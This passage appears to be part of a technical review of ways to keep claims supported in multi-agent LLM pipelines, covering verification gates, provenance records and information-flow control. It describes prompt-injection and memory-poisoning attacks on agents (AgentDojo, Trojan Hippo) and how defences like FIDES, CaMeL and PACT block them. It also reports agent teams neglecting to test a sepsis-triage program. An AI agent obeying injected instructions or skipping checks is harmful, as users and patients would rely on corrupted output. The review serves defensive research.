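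Structured fields did not reliably protect the markers. Without a strict word limit, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B preserved them slightly better in free text than in a structured schema, while DeepSeek-R1-32B did slightly better with the schema. The wording of a marker also affected whether the next agent obeyed it. GPT-5-mini revealed private information in 35 of 48 cases when the marker was "use discretion", but in 2 of 48 when it explicitly called the information confidential. A typed list of who could see each fact reduced this to zero, but reversing the entries in the list raised it to 44. These tests concern privacy, but a field for support status could also mislead later stages if an earlier stage wrongly fills it with "supported".

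Having a program carry the record is safer than having each model retype it. The 2026 paper *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* tested this with restrictions on a workflow, such as an approval that was still missing. The restriction survived in every case when the next role received it directly, but in only 65.8% of cases after a summary that put a deadline first or left the approval to someone else. The experiment introduced these rewordings deliberately, so 65.8% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary summaries weaken a restriction.

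A program can also protect the link between a claim and its source. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, store each claim's position in the answer, the source passage and a log of the run, along with hashes, short codes that change if the text changes. Their program rejected all 144 altered records in one test. But it also accepted all 16 unsupported claims that shared enough words with their sources, because its support test requires only half of a claim's words to appear in the passage. "51 patients reported more pain" would pass that test against "51 patients reported less pain". Hu and colleagues therefore report separately whether a record is intact and whether the passage supports the claim.

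### How a wrong figure becomes a conclusion

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studies gates in a pipeline for financial analysis. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, which the other stages don't see. An Analyst then calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into a short report, and a Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency.

In their main example, the Researcher's text gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% increase on the previous year. The Writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the reasoning. If the Analyst's calculation was right, the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion, so the cost actually fell by about 4%. An editor correcting the final report would therefore have to replace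 both the cost and the percentage, reverse the conclusion and remove the explanation. Before the text reached the Analyst, only the cost needed correcting.

In their experiments, Singh and Pawar used 140 questions about company filings and injected 346 errors into the Researcher's outputs. They changed percentages by 3 to 12 points and amounts by 15% to 40%. (The Boeing error is only 12.8%, so it may be an illustration rather than one of the 346.) GPT-4o then looked for suspicious figures in each stage's text without seeing any source. A program separately compared the figures with the benchmark's answers and evidence, and with the Researcher's text before the injection.

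The last column of the table comes from a later experiment that used Gemini 2.5 Flash in the pipeline instead of GPT-4o-mini. It shows the share of wrong figures that remained in the text without any checks. All values are percentages.

| Text checked | Detected by GPT-4o | Detected by the program | Wrong figure still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 |
| Analyst's | 60.4 | 73.1 | 92.2 |
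| Writer's | 53.2 | 65.0 | 65.9 |
| Reviewer's | 50.9 | 67.1 | 60.7 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as later stages transform them. This probably explains why detection fell at the Analyst's stage, where most of the wrong figures were still in the text. After that stage, many of the figures were gone, and a checker can't find a figure that the Writer left out. Some of the 23.7% of errors that neither checker caught at the end may therefore no longer have been in the report, though the comparison is rough because the two columns come from different models.

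GPT-4o could only judge whether a figure looked plausible. Other models checked the Researcher's text in the same way, and the best, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0% of the errors. It caught 98% of the changed percentages but only 86% of the changed dollar amounts, which are harder to recognise as wrong without the filing. Singh and Pawar do not report how often these models flagged correct figures, so the detection rates alone don't show whether any would make a usable gate.

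### Whether timing made the difference

The last experiment compared three versions of the pipeline. One had no checks, one had a check at the end, after the Reviewer, and one had a gate at each of the three handoffs. The end check and the gates used the same program, which compared figures with reference values.

| | No check | End check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures surviving in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
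| Reports with no injected error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors replaced with the correct value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a pipeline's checks matters more than whether it has them. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the end check could detect errors but not correct them. It couldn't change any report, so the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% must come from ordinary variation between runs. The gates could send corrections to the next stage, so the large difference between 58.4% and 16.2% shows the value of correcting errors and may show little about the value of catching them early. A fair test of timing would let the end check correct errors too, for example by returning the report to the Writer with the right figures.

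The gates also had a list of correct answers, which real pipelines lack because a designer who had one would not need the pipeline. A real gate could compare the Researcher's figures with the filing itself, but it would have to find the right line among thousands of numbers and check that the year and unit match. In the experiment, only one of 266 gate interventions rejected a correct value. A gate without the correct answers would probably make many more mistakes.

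The design also favoured early gates because every error was a plain number that entered just before the first gate. In practice, later stages introduce many errors, including most of those that Metropolitansky and Larson traced in book summaries. A gate after the first stage can't catch any of these.

### What the gates caught

The third gate, between the Writer and the Reviewer, flagged only 10.7% of the errors, mainly because the earlier gates had already led to the removal of most of the wrong figures. Singh and Pawar instead take the low rate as evidence that an error is almost impossible to recover once it is part of a narrative. But in their first experiment, a similar program detected 65.0% of the errors in the Writer's text and 67.1% in the Reviewer's, after the same transformations.

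| Gate after | Wrong figures still in the text | Flagged, as a share of all 346 | Flagged, as a share of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | about 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | about 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | about 43% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that each gate flagged only figures that were still in the text. The third gate does worse even on this measure, but it checked only the figures left after the earlier gates, which probably included many that the program could not match at any stage.

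Singh and Pawar also use the gate results to build a Markov model, in which the chance that an error escapes a gate depends only on the form it has reached. They subtract each detection rate from 1 and multiply the results:

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106.$$

This gives 10.6%, which they compare with the measured survival rate of 16.2%. They attribute the difference to figures the program missed because of rounding or a change of format.

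The multiplication is the real problem. If $E_k$ means that an error escapes gate $k$, the probability that it escapes all three is

$$P(E_1)\,P(E_2 \mid E_1)\,P(E_3 \mid E_1, E_2).$$

The second factor should cover only errors that escaped the first gate, and the third only those that escaped the first two. The rates in the model instead cover all 346 errors. Their own results give the correct answer directly. At least one gate flagged 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% escaped them all, more than twice the model's prediction. Of the errors that escaped the first gate, about 94% also escaped the other two, whereas the model's figures imply 43%. (Survival is lower than 23.1% because a later stage may drop a wrong figure that no gate flagged.)

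This result makes sense because all three gates ran the same program and missed the same kinds of errors. Adding more copies of one checker is a poor way to catch what it misses, just as adding similar models to a panel adds few independent votes. The Markov model should therefore not be used to decide how many gates a longer pipeline needs.

The second gate was still useful. It flagged about 179 errors, nearly all in figures that the first gate had already flagged. The second and third gates together found only about five errors that the first had missed. The gates marked wrong figures and told the next agent to use the corrected ones, but the Analyst often kept the wrong figure in its text, though it may sometimes have mentioned it only to correct it. If the first gate had replaced the wrong figures itself, the second would have flagged far fewer errors.

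The same weakness affected the quality of the reports. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the wrong figure was removed but not replaced with the right one, leaving a gap. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for a 0.51-point fall in quality, from 4.44 with the end check to 3.93 with gates. This comparison probably exaggerates the gates' effect. The end check changed nothing, yet its reports scored 0.28 points higher than those from the pipeline with no check, so scores can vary by at least that much between runs. Reports from the pipeline with gates scored 0.23 points lower than those with no check. The score also measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure was not marked down.

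### Giving the checker the evidence

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how the evidence available to a checker affects its verdicts, separately from the timing of the check. They asked models to judge finished agent runs, first with the full record and then with part of it hidden, keeping everything else the same. When the checker could see what a subagent returned but not how it got there, 30.9% of the previously correct verdicts became wrong or unusable. When a marker replaced the earlier history, the figure was 20.3%. Restoring the hidden material corrected 85.5% of the failures across all conditions.

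The 30.9% overstates the loss in accuracy because it leaves out verdicts that were wrong with the full record and may have become right without it. Every check happened after the run had ended, but restoring the evidence still fixed most of the failures. A late check can therefore work if the pipeline keeps the evidence and gives it to the checker. The Reviewer in the Boeing example had no filing to consult, so its approval was semantic laundering.

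Early checks still have practical advantages. The inputs are shorter, copied figures are easy to compare with their source, and correcting an error early prevents false calculations and explanations later. A designer who can add only one check should put it where most errors enter, and must measure that pipeline to find out where that is.

### Why more reviewers may not mean more checking

When several agents share a task, each may leave the checking to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept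 costs low, but no program could do both.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but small for two other models. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice.

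Across all five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix, 84% of this gap disappeared. They did not assign these behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove that less checking caused the lower scores. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant.

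Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a lead agent that was responsible for the finished system and could change any part of it.

These were programming tasks with conflicting goals, so the results don't show how often agents in a research pipeline neglect to check claims. They do suggest a risk in giving every stage a general instruction to verify its input. The summariser may leave figures unchecked because the searcher was also told to check them, and the writer may rely on the summariser in the same way. One component should be responsible for comparing the finished report with the source documents, and it should be allowed to correct any part of the report.

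### What a practical gate needs

Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose four conditions for a check inside an agent:

- A component other than the one that wrote the text makes the judgement.
- The program running the agent enforces the verdict, so the writer can't ignore it.
- Each check covers one level of the task, so a failure shows what to redo.
- The number of retries is limited, and the agent abstains when they run out.

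The gates in the financial pipeline met the first condition but not the second, because the next agent could ignore a correction. Afoud and Wu's own evidence is a pilot with an 8-billion-parameter model, and its 47 runs are too few to give reliable rates. The pilot does illustrate a sensible order for checks, in which ordinary code runs first and a model judges only what passes. Code made eight of the nine corrections without extra model calls.

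Code can check a claim only if the claim is in a form it can evaluate. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this on requirements in a user's request. A model extracted each requirement as an exact quotation plus a condition that a program could evaluate, such as a limit on a setting. The program discarded any quotation that was not in the request, then checked the final decision against the conditions. On the same runs with Qwen3-8B, the program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a model acting as checker caught 59.0%. Given a perfect list of requirements, the program let no unsafe decisions through, so its misses came from the extraction step.

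A gate for source claims could work similarly. It would confirm that each quotation appears in the source, recompute each figure with code, and use an entailment model to check whether the source supports claims in ordinary prose. Extraction would again be the weak point, because the program would check the wrong claim if the extraction was mistaken.

A strict gate also blocks good work. Chen and colleagues tested a further check on the extracted requirements, using word lists and a test for completeness, and it rejected between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. False alarms also accumulate over several handoffs. If four independent gates each wrongly flagged 11% of supported claims, as some of the models tested earlier did, they would flag about 37% of supported claims at least once. Gates that share a checker would flag fewer, because they would tend to make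 the same mistakes. When a gate flags a claim, the pipeline should recheck the source passage and try to repair the claim once before deleting it or asking a person.

When a gate corrects a figure, the pipeline also has to update everything that depends on it. In the Boeing example, a program could use the provenance records to find the 8.3% increase and the sentence about cost headwinds, then rerun the Analyst and the Writer with the correct cost.

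## Labels that track where information came from

A provenance record is of little use if a stage drops it or fills it in wrongly, and models in the relay experiments often returned incomplete records. Information-flow control, an older technique from computer security, instead has an ordinary program track sources with labels that the model never handles and so can't lose. The program labels each piece of data, works out each new text's label from the labels of the texts it was produced from, and checks the labels before the system does anything important.

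### Lattices, integrity and noninterference

Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Labels in a lattice are ordered, written $a \sqsubseteq b$ when $b$ is at least as restrictive as $a$. Any two labels have a join, $a \sqcup b$, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Anything computed from two inputs takes the join of their labels, so the total of a public salary and a secret one is secret. Data may flow only to places whose label is at least as restrictive as its own.

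A label can also be the set of people allowed to read a text, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a text that combines the two.

Labels can protect data from corruption as well as keep it secret. In 1977 Kenneth Biba applied rules similar to those for secrecy to this goal, called integrity. Under his strict rule, a trusted process may not read less trusted data, so a payroll program could not take its figures from a file that any visitor can edit. A softer version lets the process read the file but lowers the process's label to match. In the lattice, "untrusted" is the more restrictive label, so trusted $\sqcup$ untrusted = untrusted.

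In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined complete protection as noninterference, which holds when nothing one group of users does changes what another group sees. For integrity, this means that two runs with the same trusted inputs must give the same trusted outputs, even if the untrusted inputs differ. For example, a program that calculates a percentage from a trial's trusted patient counts meets this requirement if the answer stays at 61% whatever anyone types in the untrusted comments field. Two identical runs of a language model can differ, so *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of agent programs, uses a probabilistic version of noninterference.

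Integrity labels matter more than secrecy labels for the rule on unsupported claims, because they limit what may have influenced a claim. Secrecy labels limit where a claim may go, and a leaked claim can still be well supported. If each integrity label is a set of possible authors, the join of two labels is their union, so the label on a combined text lists everyone who could have written part of it. If the sets contain documents instead, the label lists every source that could have influenced a claim.

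### How FIDES labels a conversation

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent with information-flow control. An agent's prompt is a growing list of messages, including the user's request and the results of tool calls. The program labels each message and joins its label to a running label for the whole conversation. Whatever the model writes next takes the running label, because nobody can tell exactly which messages that output depended on. Before an action with consequences, such as sending an email, the program checks the labels against a policy.

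In this invented example, a hospital's agent has read three messages:

| Message | Its own label | Conversation label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| the user's request to compare the pain trial with similar trials and file a summary | trusted | trusted |
| the trial document, from the hospital's database | trusted | trusted |
| a web page about a similar drug | untrusted | untrusted |

The model now writes that 51 of the 84 patients who took the drug reported less pain. This information comes entirely from the trial document, but the sentence gets the label "untrusted", as does everything the model writes while the web page remains in the conversation. If the hospital allows only trusted text in its trial records, the program will block the entry. The same sentence would have passed if the agent had filed it before opening the web page.

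FIDES avoids much of this by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation. If a tool result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, the program stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool. It can also have a second model, which has no tools, read the contents and put its answer in a new variable. This separation builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern.

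When the agent has to see the answer before choosing its next step, it can limit the second model to a fixed format, such as yes or no. A web page can do little to steer an agent through a single yes or no, so a policy may allow such an answer even if it would block free text.

FIDES tracks data that moves directly, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. It therefore does not provide full noninterference, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive for agents. *SPA* (2026), a related design for agents that keep data between requests, covers more of these inferences by joining in a label for the context in which each step runs.

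### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from untrusted data more strictly. As Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, the agent first writes code to complete the task. An interpreter then runs the code and enforces the policies, while a separate, quarantined model processes untrusted text.

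For the pain trial, the code might fetch the document, extract the two patient counts, divide them and save the result. A corrupted document could change the counts, but it could not add a step that sends them to a stranger.

A fixed plan suits routine tasks better than research, where an agent usually picks its next search after reading the results of the last one. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing tasks, on which the tested versions of CaMeL completed none.

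### Security and completed tasks

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The benchmark also has attack tasks, in which an outsider has put instructions in text that the agent reads. When Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

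| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Label checks cut the ordinary agent's average from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only 8 of the 42 points lost. With o1, a stronger model that used the variables better, FIDES led the ordinary agent by 16 points.

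AgentDojo's own scoring counted a few attacks as successful, and Costa and colleagues reached the count of zero by excluding them after a manual review. One group of excluded attacks changed the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions. Excluding these is reasonable for an agent whose main risk is sending money or email to the wrong person, but in a research pipeline the text is the product, so these attacks matter most.

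Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, ran CaMeL on the same tasks. With Qwen-max, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini, it blocked every attack but completed only 29% to 31% of the tasks, compared with 46% to 60% for agents with no defence. The security scores are coarse, because there were only 27 attack tasks and the undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of them. The version of FIDES in this comparison did not make agents more secure on any of the five models tested. This conflicts with Costa and colleagues' results, perhaps because the two groups enforced different policies.

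### Label explosion

If a model's output might depend on everything in its prompt, its label has to be the join of all the input labels. After enough steps, every text carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one text from another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, known in older work as label creep. A GraphRAG answer about the news collection could end up with an accurate but useless label listing most of the 1,479 articles.

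Rearranging the agents reduces the spread of labels only a little. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents sharing tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a "sensitive" label. When 4 of the 20 did so, the share of calls carrying the label was about 5 percentage points higher with messages routed through a central orchestrator than with direct links between agents. A research system with one lead agent resembles the orchestrator arrangement. Using more agents and keeping the sensitive tools together both reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it. These labels concerned secrecy, but integrity labels combine in the same way.

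### Keeping only the inputs that mattered

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, shorten the label by finding out which inputs an answer needs:

1. The model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ from all the documents $C$.
2. For a less restrictive label $L'$, the program keeps only the documents that $L'$ allows, written $C_{|L'}$, and calculates how well they predict the same answer.
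3. If the loss is small enough, the model writes a new answer from the smaller set, and that answer gets the label $L'$.

The test in step 2 is

$$U(y \mid x, C) - U(y \mid x, C_{|L'}) \le \lambda,$$

where $U$ is higher the more probable the answer is, and $\lambda$ is the largest acceptable loss.

Rewriting the answer makes the new label trustworthy because the discarded documents are no longer in the prompt and can affect the new answer only through the decision to discard them. Duplicate passages, which misled the earlier removal tests, help here. If a trusted and an untrusted page give the same date, the program can drop the untrusted one. In tests with agent conversations, the method gave a less restrictive label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases.

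Other methods keep the original answer and use the model's internal values to estimate what influenced it. *GIF* (2026) measures how much small changes to each part of the prompt would shift the probabilities of the output. But Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sightline* that a weak signal of this kind can't rule out influence. Such measures contain a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the output token, so they are close to zero when $p$ is close to 1.

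The paper's tool, also called Sightline, uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. It learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate that the model used an input. When set to miss about 1% of real influences, it removed 44% to 66% of the false ones. In the paper's collection of prompts, 12% to 14% of the inputs had no effect on the output, so removing about half of those would shorten the labels by only about 5% to 9%. A prompt with fifty search results probably contains more unused material, but label explosion partly reflects how models combine their inputs.

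### Labels for each argument

Another approach is to apply strict label checks only where a mistake would be dangerous. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss, the page should influence the body of the email but not the address it is sent to. PACT, a system from Fan and colleagues, gives each argument of a tool call a role, such as "target", "command" or "content", and sets a minimum level of trust for each role.

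Every value carries its origins, a trust level and a list of unmet requirements. A value made from two others inherits all the origins and requirements of both and the lower of their trust levels, so origins accumulate across steps. In a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80% when PACT stopped tracking origins across steps, because untrusted text could lose its origin in an intermediate tool. This resembles semantic laundering, and accumulated origins prevent it as long as the program tracks them correctly. Without the roles, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 100% to 40%.

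With the three models named above, PACT blocked every AgentDojo attack and completed 38% to 46% of the tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES policy that requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message, so Fan and colleagues are wrong to contrast PACT with FIDES by saying that FIDES can only accept or reject a whole tool call. PACT's guarantee assumes that the origins are correct. When the system inferred them automatically for 20 real tools, it was right 77.4% of the time.

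PACT treats the text of a report as "content", the role that untrusted material may fill most freely, but research pipelines need tighter control there. A designer could add a stricter role for figures and findings and limit it to particular sources, but the program would still check only where the text came from.

### Following meaning through a rewrite

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for evidence that a source influenced a particular action, instead of assuming that everything in the prompt did. After a run, NeuroTaint uses the log to check the action's text for strings copied from the source, then for passages with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it asks a model whether the agent would have done the same thing with neutral text in place of the source. It also saves labels with anything the agent stores in memory, so it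 can follow a fact from one session to another.

The test of NeuroTaint used 400 scenarios, half of which involved a real flow from source to action. NeuroTaint's F1 score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a version of FIDES. The FIDES version is a weak baseline, since flagging every scenario would have scored 0.667. It flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses.

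NeuroTaint tracks meaning, and it missed 13 real flows, mostly ones in which repeated paraphrasing or a delay had weakened the resemblance to the source. It also raised 16 false alarms, mostly when the output was on the same topic as the source or the model could have learned the content in training. Judging by resemblance makes it hard to tell whether a model took a fact from a document or from its training.

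### Rules for memory

An agent that keeps notes between sessions can carry one bad note into many later reports. Jiang and colleagues built PerMIT, a system in which the main model plans and calls tools but receives stored external text only as opaque references. A gate displays the exact value and its source, and releases the value only if a person or another model confirms it.

Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this design and checked them in Lean. The first, Action Integrity, guarantees that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user confirmed for that tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, that start alike and have the same user inputs, random choices and schedule but may differ in any of their untrusted content:

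$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2) \implies \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2).$$

$\mathrm{DT}$ records everything the system displayed for confirmation and everything the reviewer decided, and $\mathrm{Beh}$ is everything the main model did. This is noninterference with one exception, which is that untrusted memory can influence the model through what the gate displays.

On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks through memory, no attack succeeded when a language model operated the gate. This held for all four main models tested. Even with a gate that accepted everything, at most 10% of the attacks succeeded.

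### What a label proves about a claim

If a program tracks labels conservatively, the origins $O(c)$ in the label of a claim $c$ satisfy

$$\{\text{documents that influenced } c\} \subseteq O(c).$$

Labels are useful for ruling documents out. If a claim cites a document that is not in its label, the citation cannot be faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, because the document had no effect on the claim. A program can detect this without calling a model. If a journal retracts an article, a program can also use the labels to list every claim that may need to be rechecked.

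Even when a label includes a document, the model may have ignored or misreported it. Jiang and colleagues state that "trust" in their system means provenance and authorisation, not factual correctness. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their quarantined model can return a wrong summary, for instance because an email contains an instruction to leave the summary empty.

The pain trial shows that a claim's label and its support are independent:

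| Sentence the model writes | Documents in its prompt | Label | Does the trial document support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% of the trial patients who took the drug reported less pain after four weeks. | trial document | trusted | yes |
| The drug relieves pain in most patients. | trial document | trusted | no |
| 61% of the trial patients who took the drug reported less pain after four weeks. | trial document and web page | untrusted | yes |
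| The drug relieves pain in all patients. | trial document and web page | untrusted | no |

The second sentence misrepresents its source, but its label is correct because every step accurately tracked its only source, a trusted document. It would therefore pass any of the integrity policies described here. A policy that accepted the second sentence and rejected the third would be working as designed.

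A model's training influences every sentence it writes, but the labels cover only the texts in the prompt. If a model summarizing a drug trial adds from memory that the drug is safe for children, the program will label that sentence as coming from the trial document. A designer could add "the model's training" as an origin for every model output. That label would be accurate, but it would not help anyone find the sentence about children, because every other sentence the model wrote would have the same label.

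### Endorsement

Under ordinary tracking, labels can only become more restrictive, so a practical system needs a controlled exception. This exception, called endorsement, lets the system treat untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose after some check. A FIDES policy can endorse an answer because it is only yes or no. In PACT, a trusted procedure can issue a certificate that covers one failed requirement and certain roles, while the data's origins stay on record. In PerMIT, someone confirms the exact value.

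None of these checks tests whether a source supports a claim, but a designer can make an endorsement depend on any check. For example, it could require a checker to compare the claim with a passage from the source documents. The checker would assess the content, which labels can't do, and the label system would keep claims that hadn't passed the check out of the report.

Ordinary tracking labels text computed from trusted inputs as trusted, which is how "The drug relieves pain in most patients" gets through. To use endorsement to track whether claims are supported, a designer has to reverse this default. Every sentence a model writes should start as "unchecked", however good its inputs are. A program that copies a checked claim word for word can keep the endorsement, but a claim that a model rewords needs a new check.

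An endorsement should also cover a complete, self-contained claim together with the passage behind it. PerMIT ties a confirmation to an exact value and a particular tool, but not to a task, a purpose or the other arguments of the call. If a reviewer confirmed only "61%" for a report-writing tool, the agent could later use the same figure for a different drug. Combining endorsed claims requires another check, because two supported sentences can mislead when placed together. Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest reviewing the joint meaning of merged memories and giving the result a new endorsement.

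A mistaken endorsement can do more harm than no endorsement. In the earlier example, a checker caught 67 of 100 unsupported claims. If it endorsed every claim it didn't catch, the other 33 would move on marked as checked, and later stages would have less reason to recheck them.

Adding reviewers may not solve this. PerMIT also has a shared version, in which an entry becomes available to everyone after enough users endorse it. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, correlated errors among reviewers made a poisoned entry more likely to be promoted. Weak reviewers also reject good material. With Kimi-K2.5 as the main model, a score for useful memory abilities fell from 90 with a perfect gate to 50 when a small Qwen model operated the gate.

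An endorsement should record which checker accepted the claim, which passage the claim was checked against, and with what confidence. A later stage with a better checker can then repeat the comparison, which it could not do if the only label were "trusted".

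## Restricting what a stage is able to write

Integrity labels control where a model's text may go but don't limit what the model writes. A designer can instead restrict the output itself to make certain kinds of unsupported text impossible. The simplest restriction is to let a stage only copy. Steps that use a language model are usually generative in Metropolitansky and Larson's sense, but a program around the model can limit them to copying.

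### Copying by reference

When a model quotes sentences by ID, as in VeriTrail's evidence collection, every quoted sentence is in the source, even if the model has misunderstood the task or followed a malicious instruction on a web page.

The choice of sentences can still mislead. Suppose a fuller account of the pain trial also covered 82 patients who took a placebo, and 50 of them (61%) reported less pain, the same share as in the drug group. A stage that returns only the sentence about the drug copies accurately, but its output makes the drug look effective. A copied sentence can also lose the heading or earlier sentence that gave it its meaning. A program can reduce this second problem by printing the heading and neighbouring sentences too.

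Some commercial products return exact passages from the source alongside an ordinary answer. Anthropic's Citations feature, released in 2025, adds pointers to passages the developer has supplied and quotes their exact text. The pointers always lead to real passages, but the model writes the answer freely, so a quotation may be genuine and still not support the sentence it accompanies.

### Choosing the evidence before writing

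Selection-Inference, which Antonia Creswell and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, splits reasoning into pairs of model calls. The first call picks relevant facts from the context. The second receives only those facts and draws one conclusion, which is added to the context for the next round. With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters more than doubled its score on ten sets of logic problems. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) applied the same order to writing. Its pipeline selects short spans from the sources and then writes from them, so the selected spans serve as citations. These citations were far shorter than those of earlier systems and cut fact-checking time by almost half.

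A writing call that receives only the selected spans can't rely on any other retrieved passage, which removes one cause of unfaithful citations. It may still add something from the model's parametric knowledge, and the selection may leave out a qualification, as the summary did with Ann Lee's quarrel.

Some newer systems drop the writing step. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (*ACL-Verbatim*, 2026) built a question-answering system for about 114,000 computational linguistics papers. Its answers consist entirely of text copied from the papers, so the researchers call it "hallucination-free".

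The test of the selection used 20 search queries and five retrieved passages for each, with the words that best answered the query marked. The best system was a small model with 150 million parameters. About 65% of the words it selected were marked, and it found 45% of all the marked words. Mistral Small, a much larger model, found 73% of the marked words with one prompt, but only 34% of the words it selected were marked.

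One query asked for the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection. A retrieved passage gave many statistics about a dataset but nothing about downsampling, and four of the models quoted from it anyway. A reader of such an answer could easily mistake a genuine but irrelevant number for the one requested.

No system can be expected to match the marked words perfectly, because choosing the most useful words is partly a matter of taste. Recski and colleagues marked the words themselves and could not properly measure agreement between annotators. The system copies its text from a converted version of each PDF, in which placeholders replace figures and some formulas. If the conversion garbles a table, the system will quote the garbled version exactly.

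### Constrained decoding

A model can also mix quotations with its own sentences. Even if it is prompted to put quotations in brackets, it generates the words inside them the same way as any others, so they may not be in the source. Constrained decoding prevents this. Before the model picks each token, a program rules out every token that would break a rule, in this case that bracketed text must match the source.

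Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed a system called CHyD for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow approved manuals to the letter. The model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket. After that, it may only continue an exact quotation or close the bracket. Let $l_t(v)$ be the model's score for token $v$ at step $t$, and let $F_t$ be the set of tokens that would extend the quotation to a longer exact match with a retrieved passage. The program replaces the scores with

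$$l'_t(v) = \begin{cases} l_t(v) & \text{if } v \in F_t \text{ or } v \text{ closes the bracket} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A score of $-\infty$ gives a token zero probability. If the passages contain "August 2, 1955" and no other date in August, a quotation that starts with "August" can continue with "2" but not with "1955".

The table compares CHyD with SEMQA, an older method in which the model writes its quotations freely. The figures are percentages averaged over four sets of questions. An exact match is a quotation identical to the reference answer.

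| Model | Quotations found in the source, free | Quotations found in the source, constrained | Exact matches, free | Exact matches, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 100.0 | 20.1 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 63.9 | 98.5 | 24.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.1 | 100.0 | 32.8 | 32.6 |

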